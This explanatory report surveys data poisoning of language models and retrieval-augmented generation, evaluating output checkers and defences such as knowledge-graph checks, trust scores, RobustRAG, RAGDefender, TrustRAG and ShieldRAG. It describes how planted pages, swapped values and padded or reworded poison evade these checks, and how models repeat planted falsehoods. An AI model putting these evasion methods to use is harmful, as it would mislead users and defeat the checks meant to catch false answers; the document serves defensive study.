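The output checker that Alber and colleagues built uses a knowledge graph called BIOS, which a program compiled from medical papers. It stores facts as triplets of a concept, a relation and another concept. The researchers removed synonyms, which left 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. The check has four steps:

1. Extraction: GPT-4 turns the medical statements in a passage into triplets.
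2. Matching: a small language model, MedCPT, converts each concept and relation into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for terms with similar meanings. The program uses these lists to find the closest terms in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If an exact match exists, it discards the looser ones.
3. Lookup: the program tests whether the graph contains the matched triplet.
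4. Negation: if the original statement contains a negation such as "does not treat", the program reverses the verdict.

The checker accepts a statement if it affirms a matched triplet that is in the graph or denies one that is not. It flags all other statements as potentially harmful.

Aspirin and hemorrhagic stroke show why the last step is necessary. Aspirin makes blood less likely to clot, so it is not a treatment for hemorrhagic stroke, which is bleeding in the brain.

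| Statement | Matched triplet | In the graph? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke | aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke | No | Flag |
| Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke | aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke | No | Accept, because the statement denies the triplet |

Both statements match the same triplet because "treats" and "does not treat" have similar embeddings. Without the negation step, the checker would flag the correct statement.

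The same step creates a weakness, because any gap in the graph counts as support for a denial. If a drug can damage the liver but the graph lacks that fact, the checker would accept the false statement that the drug does not damage it. An attacker who wants to play down risks, as the false articles did, would produce many such denials.

### What the checker caught, and what it flagged by mistake

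On whole passages, the checker had a precision of 80.3%, a recall of 91.9% and an F1 of 85.7%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3%, but that figure is the recall for single triplets.

The lookup itself makes few errors. Alber and colleagues tested it on true triplets from the graph and false ones made by shuffling some of them, and F1 was 99.3%. F1 fell to 80.5% for triplets from real text, so most of the errors there come from extraction, matching and facts that the graph lacks.

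Precision and recall do not directly show how often the checker flags harmless text. The reported accuracy of 78.1% makes it possible to work this out. If p is the share of passages that are harmful, then:

- missed harmful passages make up (1 − 0.919)p = 0.081p of the total;
- false alarms make up 0.919p × (1 − 0.803)/0.803 = 0.225p.

The checker's misses and false alarms together make up the 21.9% of passages it got wrong. If p is the share of passages that were harmful, then 0.306p = 0.219, so p is about 0.715. Out of 1,000 passages, about 715 were harmful and 285 were harmless. The checker wrongly flagged about 161 of the harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of about 56%.

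This makes the F1 of 85.7% much less impressive. A program that flagged every passage would score about 83% on the same test, because most of the passages were harmful. In a hospital where only 10% of passages were harmful, a checker with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 15%. Doctors who got five or six false alarms for every real one would probably start to ignore all the alarms.

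Changing the graph changed the results considerably. The false-alarm rates below come from the same calculation.

| Graph | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | 80.3% | 91.9% | 85.7% | 56% |
| UMLS | 72.1% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 92% |

UMLS is a thesaurus from the US National Institutes of Health that links terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies. The researchers found that it contained few relations other than synonyms. It had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, for example, so the checker could not confirm that removing the appendix treats appendicitis. Recall was higher with UMLS mainly because the checker flagged nearly everything.

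Better extraction might remove many of the false alarms. With manual extraction instead of GPT-4's, accuracy rose to 85.5%, and the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 22%. That test seems to have used a different mix of passages, about half of them harmful, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### A safety prompt, retrieval and fine-tuning

Alber and colleagues also tried three common ways to make a poisoned model safer. None of them significantly reduced harmful output.

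- Safety prompt: they added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful answers.
- Retrieval: they searched 23.5 million PubMed abstracts and put the closest one before each prompt.
- Fine-tuning: they trained the model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

The researchers tested the first two remedies on the model with 0.001% poisoned training data and the third on a model with 0.1%. They warn that their models were not instruction-tuned, so the models had not learned to follow requests or make good use of retrieved text. Such a model mostly continues whatever text it receives, so a safety instruction may have little effect. The remedies could work better in a finished product.

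The test may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The 0.001% model had the lowest level of poisoning at which the researchers could detect any increase in harm. If a remedy removed half of that small increase, the effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The results give no reason to rely on these remedies instead of an output check, though they do not show that the remedies are useless.

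### Why separate evidence helps

The graph checker can work on a poisoned model because its verdict depends only on the statement and the graph. The false articles changed the model's statements but added no triplets to BIOS. If the model had learned from a thousand articles that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke, the graph would still lack that triplet and the checker would still flag the claim. The checker also needs no information about which facts the attacker chose. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, points out that the checker does not depend on a particular model, so a hospital could keep it when changing models.

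The evidence was not completely separate from the training data, however. BIOS was built from PubMed abstracts and papers, which The Pile also includes. This overlap did not matter in the experiment because the researchers added their false articles only to the models' training data. In practice, a fraudulent paper that reached PubMed could teach the model a false claim and also put the matching triplet in the graph. The checker would then accept the claim. Any source that an attacker can edit has the same problem, whether it is a graph or a searchable document collection. A graph that experts maintain from their own sources would be safer, but someone would have to fund that work.

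A language model that judges from memory offers much less protection if it learned from the same web text as the generator. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, note that language models used as evaluators are open to poisoning too. Suppose such a judge catches a share r of the planted falsehoods that it has not learned, and none of those it has. If it has learned a share s of them, then

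recall on planted falsehoods = r(1 − s).

With r = 0.9, recall is 90% if the judge learned none of the falsehoods and 45% if it learned half. An ordinary test on accidental errors would show about 90% recall in either case, so it would not reveal the difference. Choosing a judge from another company may not help much, since both companies may have collected the same web pages.

The graph checker also relies on a language model, GPT-4, to extract the triplets. If GPT-4 had learned the same falsehoods, it might still extract the triplets correctly, since it only has to report what the passage states. That task is easier to protect from poisoning than judging whether a claim is true.

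### Facts that the graph lacks

Alber and colleagues' checker treats a missing triplet as a sign of harm. This makes it sensitive to invented claims, but it also flags true statements that are missing from the graph. FAITH, the checker by Zhou and colleagues, looks for the shortest path between two concepts, which may pass through several others, and scores the claim from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported). If it cannot match a concept to the graph, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the answer's score. This avoids a false alarm, but an attacker could promote an invented drug without lowering that score.

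FAITH used UMLS, the source that had performed poorly in the earlier study, in a recent version with more than 23 million relationships. Its scores correlated with clinicians' judgements at 0.70, higher than any other method in the comparison. The claim that clinicians marked as the worst in an answer was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time. FAITH follows paths instead of requiring a direct link, which may explain part of the improvement over the earlier UMLS result, although the two studies measured different things. Its performance depended on the quality of its graph, and fell when the researchers deleted 20% of the concepts or added 20% false links. They tested it on ordinary models, not poisoned ones, so its recall on planted falsehoods is unknown.

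The checker of Alber and colleagues makes errors when its knowledge graph is out of date. If regulators approve a drug after the graph's last update, the checker will flag a true statement about what the drug treats. If they later withdraw an older drug because it is dangerous, the checker will keep accepting the statement that it is a treatment until somebody removes the triplet. Frequent updates reduce this problem, but each update could also introduce false information into the graph.

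### Harm that no single statement contains

An answer can be harmful because of what it omits. Suppose it recommends a drug that treats the patient's condition but leaves out that the drug is dangerous in pregnancy. Every triplet in the answer is in the graph, so the checker accepts it. A stage could look up each recommended drug's recorded dangers and require the answer to mention them, but Alber and colleagues' checker does not do this. Simple triplets also leave out doses and timing, so a correct drug at ten times the correct dose can pass.

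A model trained on poisoned text can also repeat a false story without its most checkable details. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged only 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the trained model's 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for a model trained on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a check that searched for it would have missed the other 8.

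In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described the charges as arrests for arson led to false claims of arrests in 58% of responses. A checker therefore has to test the relation between the people and the crime as well as the number. Triplets work well for this if the graph distinguishes a charge from an arrest.

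Decisions are harder to check, because a model can use a false fact without stating it. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then had them play a game. In each round, a fixed rule chose one of eight city cards based on the model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. Across eight models, the poisoned versions preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons, but poisoning raised the share of rounds in which the rule chose it by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. In the smallest model, poisoning changed a correct choice to the false capital in 63 rounds, and in 26 of those the model still preferred the country's true capital when asked directly.

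Correcting the fact did not always repair the decisions. In one experiment, the researchers trained poisoned models further on true statements until they preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. These models still led to the right card in only 10.8% of rounds, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing, while clean models with the same extra training reached 88.4%. Accuracy was 82.7% when the original poisoning had added false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them. A checker that looked up only the stated capital would accept nearly all the answers from both groups of corrected models, even though one group chose cards no better than guessing.

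## Why can an answer taken from a poisoned document pass the check?

An answer taken from a poisoned document can pass because the checker often uses the same document as its evidence. If a planted page lists parental leave as 6 weeks and the staff assistant answers "6 weeks", the page fully supports the answer, so even a checker that never misjudged support would approve it.

### One page as both source and evidence

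Some designers choose this arrangement deliberately. Yu and colleagues define faithfulness "strictly with respect to the retrieved context", and consider this especially important where the retrieved documents are the authoritative record. This makes sense for a staff handbook, for example, unless an attacker can edit it.

A better checker would not help. Suppose Company A gives 6 weeks of parental leave, and a page in its handbook states this. Company B gives 16 weeks, but an attacker has planted a page with the same wording as Company A's, and the search returns only that page. At both companies, the checker receives the claim "Parental leave is 6 weeks" and the same text, so it returns the same verdict. It could reject the false answer at Company B only by also rejecting the true one at Company A. The same problem arises with any text that the generator and checker share, including false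 facts stored in an AI agent's memory.

Sometimes the search also returns the true page. The table compares the two situations using the support and contradiction scores described earlier, and its probabilities are invented.

| Retrieved pages | Draft answer | Highest support | Highest contradiction | Support minus contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page only | 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
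| Planted page only | 16 weeks | 0.02 | 0.95 | −0.93 |
| Planted page and true page | 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Planted page and true page | 16 weeks | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

If the checker is given only the planted page, it accepts the false answer and flags the true one. If it is given both the planted page and a correct one, it accepts either answer when it measures only support. Subtracting a contradiction score from the support score reveals that the pages conflict, but not which one is right.

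The stage can even help the attacker. If the generator answers "16 weeks" from its training despite the planted page, a correction feature like Microsoft's would change the 16 to the page's 6.

This argument applies only when the checker has no other evidence and the planted page looks genuine. A rule extracted earlier from the true handbook would still contradict "6 weeks", and a defence that examines the documents might detect something odd about the planted page.

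### How often planted text changes the answer

The attacker succeeds only if the search returns the planted text and the generator repeats it. *PoisonedRAG* reported success on about 90% of targeted questions with five planted texts per question. Its generator was PaLM 2, a Google model that is no longer available. Five texts make up about 0.0002% of a collection of millions, according to *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026).

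Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack with GPT-4o mini in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and it succeeded on 62% to 91% of targeted questions across five standard datasets. When they expanded each collection with many more texts containing the right answers, success fell to between 3% and 11% on the largest versions. A different attack still succeeded on 12% to 44% of questions on those versions.

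The number of correct texts matters because the search returns only a few results. For most questions in one of the original datasets, only one of the top five results contained the right answer, which left room for planted texts. A company handbook probably resembles that dataset, since a fact such as the length of parental leave may appear on only one page.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ten language models from early 2025 or earlier. All were vulnerable, though Claude was much more resistant than the others.

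Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, found much lower rates. With six planted passages per question, five models gave the attacker's answer 15% to 22% of the time, against about 1% without an attack. Correct answers fell from 28–47% of responses to 19–35%. Abstentions and other wrong answers, which the attack success rate does not count, made up 47% to 66% of responses under attack. Lee and Kim emphasise this figure, but it was slightly higher without the attack, at 52% to 71%. The models abstained less often under attack, so the attacker's answers seem to have replaced some abstentions as well as some correct answers.

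The studies score answers differently, so their attack success rates are not directly comparable. Lee and Kim count an attack as successful only if the extracted answer exactly matches the attacker's, while Zhang and colleagues use a language model to judge success. *GuardRAG* (2026), which tests a defence, counts any response that contains the false answer as a successful attack, even one such as "One page gives 6 weeks, but this is wrong".

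None of the models in the two benchmarks is among the strongest of late 2026, so current products may resist planted text better. But when such an attack succeeds, the checking stage adds little protection if it checks the answer against the same passages. Lee and Kim's planted passages, for example, are written to support the attacker's answer, so an accurate entailment checker would approve nearly all the successful attacks.

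### Scoring the documents as well as the answer

Giri and colleagues built a checker that looks for signs of poisoning in the retrieved documents and also tests whether they support the answer. It has two stages:

1. Before generation: a detector estimates P, the probability that the retrieved text is poisoned. It looks for suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and documents whose content differs sharply from the rest. Another component estimates C, how consistent the documents are with each other.
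2. After generation: an entailment classifier compares the answer with each document and produces F, which the researchers call factuality. If no document gives a meaningful signal of support, F is set to 0.5.

The checker combines the three numbers into a trust score:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P),

and flags the response if T is below 0.5.

Despite its name, F measures whether the source supports the answer, not whether the answer is true. Suppose an attacker edits the handbook page so that 16 weeks becomes 6, and the assistant repeats the new number. F might be 0.95 and C 0.9. In the researchers' tests, P averaged about 0.32 for edits of this kind. The trust score would then be 0.38 + 0.315 + 0.17 = 0.865, far above the cut-off.

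The formula has another weakness, which the researchers noticed. Because P has a weight of only 0.25, even certain poisoning can lower the score by no more than 0.25. They therefore added a dampener, which multiplies T by

d(P) = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.7) / 0.3 when P is above 0.7,

and leaves T unchanged otherwise. In their example, T is 0.59 and P is 0.9. The dampener is then 0.73, which lowers the trust score to 0.43, and the checker flags the response. For the edited handbook page, P is too low to activate it.

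The main tests used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator. Each run asked 50 questions twice, once with clean documents and once with 30% of the documents poisoned, which gave about 15 poisoned samples and 85 clean ones. The examples in the table apply each type of corruption to the leave policy.

| Type of corruption | Example | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
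|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted instruction | The page gains a line telling the model to answer "6 weeks" | 100% | 80% to 100% |
| Contradiction | The page still gives 16 weeks but gains a sentence denying it | 53.3% | 30% to 75% |
| Subtle change | The page gains a false qualifier, such as "in exceptional cases" | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| Swapped entity | The page gives 6 weeks instead of 16 | 0% | 0% to 20% |
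| Mixture of all four | | 40% | 20% to 64% |

The intervals are wide because recall is calculated from only 15 samples per run. Recall clearly differs between inserted instructions and swapped entities, but the true recall for contradictions and subtle changes could be similar.

Inserted instructions are easy to detect because they contain telltale phrases and clash with the rest of the document, but a swapped number does neither. Giri and colleagues conclude that detecting swaps requires knowledge from outside the retrieved documents, and that adjusting the weights or fetching more documents would not be enough.

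They also recalculated the results for the mixed run using each signal separately. Entailment alone missed all 15 poisoned samples and, judging by the reported accuracy, raised one false alarm. The poison detector alone caught 8 of the 15 with 2 false alarms, while the full score with the dampener caught 6 with no false alarms.

The 0% result fits the shared-evidence argument but is not a clean test of it. The researchers designed F to reward support and ignore contradiction, because their classifier gave contradiction scores of about 0.99 to both unrelated text and real contradictions. They also measured whether the checker detected a poisoned document, not whether the answer was false. A high trust score therefore counted as a miss even if the generator ignored the planted text and answered correctly, or if the search never returned the poisoned document.

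Results also varied between datasets. In a test with 40 secure-coding rules, recall was again 100% for inserted instructions but fell to 0% for contradictions. Recall for swapped entities rose to 58%, apparently because a changed identifier or value conflicted with other rules, but only 29% of the flags were right. On the FEVER fact-checking dataset, the full checker was right 73% of the time, while trusting every response would have been right about 85% of the time.

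The generator's writing style also affects the check. Qwen 3.5 35B gave longer and more hedged answers than Llama, which lowered their entailment scores. With Qwen as the generator, the checker wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 clean samples. An attacker's false answer in short, direct prose could therefore score higher than a true answer that is carefully hedged.

### Greater confidence and agreement

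Some checkers look for uncertainty in the generator instead of comparing the answer with documents. These checkers may be even less useful against planted text. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned documents made a model more confident and its answers more consistent.

They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions that require combining facts from several documents. The clean version of each question came with five ordinary documents. In the poisoned version, two planted documents replaced two of the ordinary ones. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote:

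confidence = (1/T) × the sum over t of P(y_t given the earlier tokens and the documents),

where T is here the number of tokens in the answer and y_t is the token at position t. They also ran each question ten times and compared the answers. With planted documents, average confidence was higher and the ten answers differed less from each other.

If poisoned answers vary less than clean ones, checks based on agreement, such as SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, would tend to rank the poisoned answers as more trustworthy. The checks' AUROC for separating poisoned answers from clean ones could then fall below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A stricter cut-off would not help, because it would flag many clean answers before it reached the poisoned ones. But Ren and colleagues did not run SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy on these answers, and the measurements come from one small model and one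 dataset.

The effect may also come more from the planted documents' clarity than from their falsehood. They were written to lead the model to a particular answer, while the clean documents often required it to combine several facts and may not always have contained all of them. A true handbook page that plainly gives 16 weeks might make a model just as confident as a planted page that gives 6. If so, agreement between samples mostly measures how clearly the evidence points to one answer.

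### Giving up a correct answer

A generator that already knows the right answer could ignore a planted page. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested how often this happens, using 100 questions from TruthfulQA. Without any documents, GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly and Llama-3.1-8B about half. Yigit-Sert then gave each model three passages per question and measured how often it no longer answered correctly. The prompt told the models to use the passages and, if they conflicted, to choose the most reliable information.

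| Passages supplied | Known answers lost, GPT-4o | Known answers lost, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two clean, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One clean, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

False passages overrode more than half of the correct answers that the models gave from memory. In one example, a model answered from memory that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but answered 97 billion after receiving the false passages.

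GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 known answers with clean passages and 42 with false ones, so falsehood accounts for a net increase of only 14. The clean passages came from an uncurated automatic search of Wikipedia, and some may not have contained the answer.

Yigit-Sert rated the confidence of answers from 0 for hedged or uncertain wording to 2 for assertive wording. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged 0.4 or less, so at least 60% of them scored 0. In many of these, GPT-4o probably said that the passages did not settle the question, which Yigit-Sert counted as incorrect because the answer omitted the known fact. The false passages instead produced assertive wrong answers, which are more likely to mislead a reader.

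An entailment check could make the outcome worse. Given three false passages, GPT-4o still answered 32 of the 74 questions correctly. Yigit-Sert intended the passages to contradict the correct answers. If they did, a perfect entailment checker that blocked every answer it flagged would withhold all 32 and let through any wrong answers the model had copied from the passages.

A language model acting as judge might recognise from its training that 97 billion is wrong. But GPT-4o often abandoned correct answers when it received false passages, and a judge that receives the same passages might do so too. For a private fact such as a company's leave policy, the judge's training data probably wouldn't contain the correct answer.

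### A false web page repeated by ChatGPT and Google

In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tricked ChatGPT and Google's AI with an article on his own website. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the article ranked technology journalists by their skill at competitive hot dog eating, cited an invented contest in South Dakota, and put Germain first. Within 24 hours, both products were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it.

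Germain had also written an article about traffic officers supposedly famous for hula-hooping. When the interview's host searched for this topic during the recording, Google's AI Overview presented the invented officers as real, including a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland.

If Google's check on AI Overviews compared these responses only with Germain's articles, it would have found them fully supported. Looking for contradictions would probably not have helped either, because nobody had published a page denying that the contest took place. Invented events are particularly easy to plant, since honest sources have no reason to mention them.

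Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to displace Germain with an article about a later contest, but the AI tool still named him champion. Germain thinks his claim had an advantage because other pages repeated it, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. He also reports serious uses of the same technique, such as a company publishing a fake study to promote a medical product.

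Widely known falsehoods may be harder to spread in this way. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that, in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One likely reason for the chatbots' success is that many reliable pages already contradict well-known propaganda, much like the extra correct texts that Zhang and colleagues added to their collections. But published corrections do not always prevent the error. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims circulating online, before and after it published articles about those claims.

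## What is gained by checking the evidence as well as the answer?

Checking the evidence can stop many false answers that a check of the answer alone would pass. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the best defence cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 5%. The gain depends on having something to compare a planted page with. Giri and colleagues' trust score relied mainly on signs of poisoning within the retrieved documents, and caught none of the swapped values in its main test. Other methods compare the pages with each other, with the language model's own knowledge, or with an official record.

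### Answering from each page separately

In an ordinary pipeline, the generator receives all the retrieved pages in one prompt, so a single planted page can control the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each page (or small group of pages) separately and the system then combines the answers.

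For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Voting works badly for free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. One version extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without using the pages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted page can add at most 1 to any token's total.

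With voting, RobustRAG can guarantee the result for some questions, whatever the planted pages contain. Suppose the search returns k pages and the attacker controls k′ of them, which push out the k′ lowest-ranked honest pages. Among the k − k′ honest pages that remain, let v₁ be the number of votes for the most popular answer and v₂ the number for the runner-up. The attacker cannot change the result if

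v₁ − v₂ > k′,

because k′ planted pages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. With five retrieved pages, this means:

- One planted page leaves four honest ones, and the lead must be at least two votes. A split of 3 to 1 is enough. A split of 2 to 1, with one page giving no answer, is not.
- Two planted pages leave three honest ones, which must all give the same answer.
- Three planted pages leave two honest ones. Their lead can be at most two votes, so there is no guarantee.

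A company handbook will often fail this condition. If only one page gives the length of parental leave, the lead is 1 to 0, and a single planted page can tie the vote. The guarantee also covers only whether the result is stable, not whether it is true. If three genuine but outdated pages agree on 12 weeks, adding two pages cannot change the answer, whether those pages are planted or correct.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on small, older models with ten retrieved pages, one of them planted. They could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. In actual attacks, the attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 97% on short-answer questions without the defence. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary pipeline. When half of the pages were planted, the guarantee covered no questions.

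### Removing pages that look alike

An attacker who writes several pages for one question tends to produce pages that resemble each other. RAGDefender, by Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, uses this to filter the pages before the generator receives them. For questions that a single page can answer, it works as follows:

1. It sorts the retrieved pages into two clusters by similarity of meaning.
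2. It picks out the most characteristic words in the whole set and counts the pages that contain more than half of them.
3. If that count is at most half of the pages, it takes the size of the smaller cluster as the number of planted pages. Otherwise it takes the size of the larger one.
4. It removes that many pages, choosing those that appear in the most similar pairs.

If the search returns the true handbook page and four near-copies of a planted page that gives 6 weeks, a vote would choose 6 weeks, but the filter should remove the copies and keep the handbook page. In a test with four planted pages for every genuine one, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate on a Gemini model from 89% to 2%, while RobustRAG left it at 69%. RAGDefender makes no extra calls to a language model and ran about 12 times as fast as RobustRAG.

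The same rule can remove honest pages. Suppose the company has copied its leave policy word for word into the staff FAQ, the onboarding guide and the intranet, and an attacker plants one page. There are again four similar pages and one different one. If the most characteristic words come from the copied text, the filter removes all four honest pages and passes only the planted one to the generator. Agreement counts in a page's favour in RobustRAG but against it in RAGDefender, and either approach can be wrong. The clustering rule also removes at least one page every time, even without an attack, because neither cluster can be empty.

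TrustRAG filters the pages and then checks those that remain. According to *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it clusters the pages by meaning and then measures how much wording the pages in a cluster share, so that it doesn't discard a legitimate page just for covering the same topic as the others. The model then compares the remaining pages with its own knowledge to resolve conflicts.

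These filters also discard legitimate pages. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran several of them on the same documents, using an ordinary desktop processor.

| Filter | Honest pages removed | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | 5.7% | 0.02 seconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 24.4% | 0.13 seconds |
| Keeping the largest set of pages that do not contradict each other | 42.0% | 7.3 seconds |

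Kumar and Sahaym also found that some filters had done better in tests because of the way researchers build their attacks. The published code for PoisonedRAG puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted page, and at least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed used pages of this kind. When they deleted the question and changed nothing else, searches still returned 93% of the planted pages, but a filter called RAGuard missed 76% of them instead of 19%. The first stage of TrustRAG went from missing none of the planted medical pages to missing 83% after Kumar and Sahaym padded those pages to a normal length with shuffled, meaningless words. An attacker could make either change with little effort.

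### Using what the model already knows

If the retrieved pages conflict, the language model's own knowledge may resolve the conflict. AstuteRAG prompts the model to write down its knowledge relevant to the question, then combine it with the retrieved pages, with each item labeled by source. The model groups the items that agree, identifies conflicts and chooses the answer that seems most reliable.

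ShieldRAG, the method of Wei and colleagues, adds a second search:

1. A filter discards pages that share too few words with the question, or suspiciously many.
2. The model drafts an answer from each remaining page separately.
3. The system rewrites the question around each draft answer and searches again, excluding the pages that produced the drafts.
4. The model removes irrelevant and unsupported claims from the new pages, writes down what it knows without any pages, and answers from both.

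Without the exclusion in step 3, a planted page could serve as evidence for its own claim. In a test with five planted pages per question, removing the exclusion lowered accuracy from 77% to 64% and raised the attack success rate from 5% to 19%. Even with the exclusion, the second search returned at least one planted page for 58% of the questions. The exclusion can also remove the page with the correct answer. If the handbook page and the planted page both produce drafts, the system excludes both, and there may be no other page about the length of leave.

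Wei and colleagues compared ShieldRAG with earlier defences, using a mix of pages from three kinds of attack. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five retrieved pages per question.

| Defence | Correct, no planted pages | Correct, five planted pages | Attacker's answer, one planted page | Attacker's answer, five planted pages | Running time |
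|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 30% | 22% | 64% | 1.0× |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 29% | 15% | 58% | 3.4× |
| AstuteRAG | 80% | 64% | 4% | 20% | 1.6× |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 68% | 3% | 13% | 2.0× |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 77% | 3% | 5% | 4.9× |

RobustRAG does badly with five planted pages per question, as expected from its voting condition. The three defences that use the model's own knowledge do much better. But the same model answered 81% of these questions correctly without search, which is better than any defence in the table did with five planted pages. On the other two question sets, the best defence scored within two percentage points of the model's score without search.

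The questions are about public facts that a model may already know, such as where the San Jose Sharks play. A model would not know a company's leave policy, so these results probably overstate how well AstuteRAG, TrustRAG and ShieldRAG would protect a staff assistant. Memory was not the only thing that helped, since ShieldRAG still answered 68% of the questions correctly when Wei and colleagues removed the step in which the model writes down what it knows. The model could still use its memory when writing the final answer, though.

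### Comparisons by other researchers

In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, TrustRAG again did better than the other two older defences, but this time RobustRAG kept out the attacker's answer better than AstuteRAG did. They ran seven attacks that aim at a particular false answer, again on Natural Questions but with GPT-4o mini. The attacks succeeded on 51% to 97% of questions without a defence, 33% to 69% with AstuteRAG, 23% to 31% with RobustRAG and 3% to 6% with TrustRAG. TrustRAG's accuracy was about 70%, so most of its failures were wrong answers other than the attacker's, or no answer. Two simpler filters, which look for unusual wording or unusual numerical representations of a page, made almost no difference.

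A defence can also create errors. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) saved the retrieved pages for each question and ran the same model on them with and without a defence. On 100 questions that require combining facts, each with one planted page, an adapted version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. These counts were based on whether the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. When the researchers read the 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

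When a language model judged whether each response endorsed the false answer, it counted 11 endorsements with TrustRAG and 35 without it. The first scoring rule had shown none of this benefit. On Natural Questions, the choice of rule also changed which defence scored better. TrustRAG produced more responses containing the false answer than an adapted version of RobustRAG (46 against 42), but fewer that endorsed it (7 against 20).

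Dahal and Xiong also tried telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence. With that instruction, endorsements of the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on the first question set and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. A developer who adds such a warning without testing it could make the product worse.

A stronger model might change these percentages, but the dependence on honest pages or prior knowledge is less likely to disappear.

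### Many false pages and a lone true one

Agreement between pages is good evidence only if their authors worked independently. If three independent pages each have a 10% chance of giving the same false figure, the chance that all three give it is 0.1%. If one person wrote all three and has a 10% chance of lying, the chance is 10%, and the second and third pages add no evidence. The text of the pages may not show whether they are independent. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that when planted pages outnumber the useful honest ones, even a person could not answer reliably from the pages alone.

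Methods that look for a page that differs from the rest have the same trouble once most of the pages are planted. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector based on the pages' retrieval scores. With one planted page per question, it intercepted 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer, but with five it intercepted none.

A true correction can look like an attack. Suppose the company raises parental leave from 16 to 18 weeks and publishes one new page, while four old pages still give 16. A majority vote across the pages would give 16. A filter that removes contradictory pages would probably discard the new one, and a model that had learned the old policy would also give 16. RAGDefender might keep the new page, but only for the same reason it would keep a lone planted page.

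The new page could explain that the policy has changed, but attackers can write that too. Kumar and Sahaym list attacks in which the planted text claims that the latest data confirm the false answer, or adds recent dates and endorsements from institutions. Xiang and colleagues ignore dates and search rankings for this reason. Ignoring them protects against fake updates but also discards information that could identify real ones.

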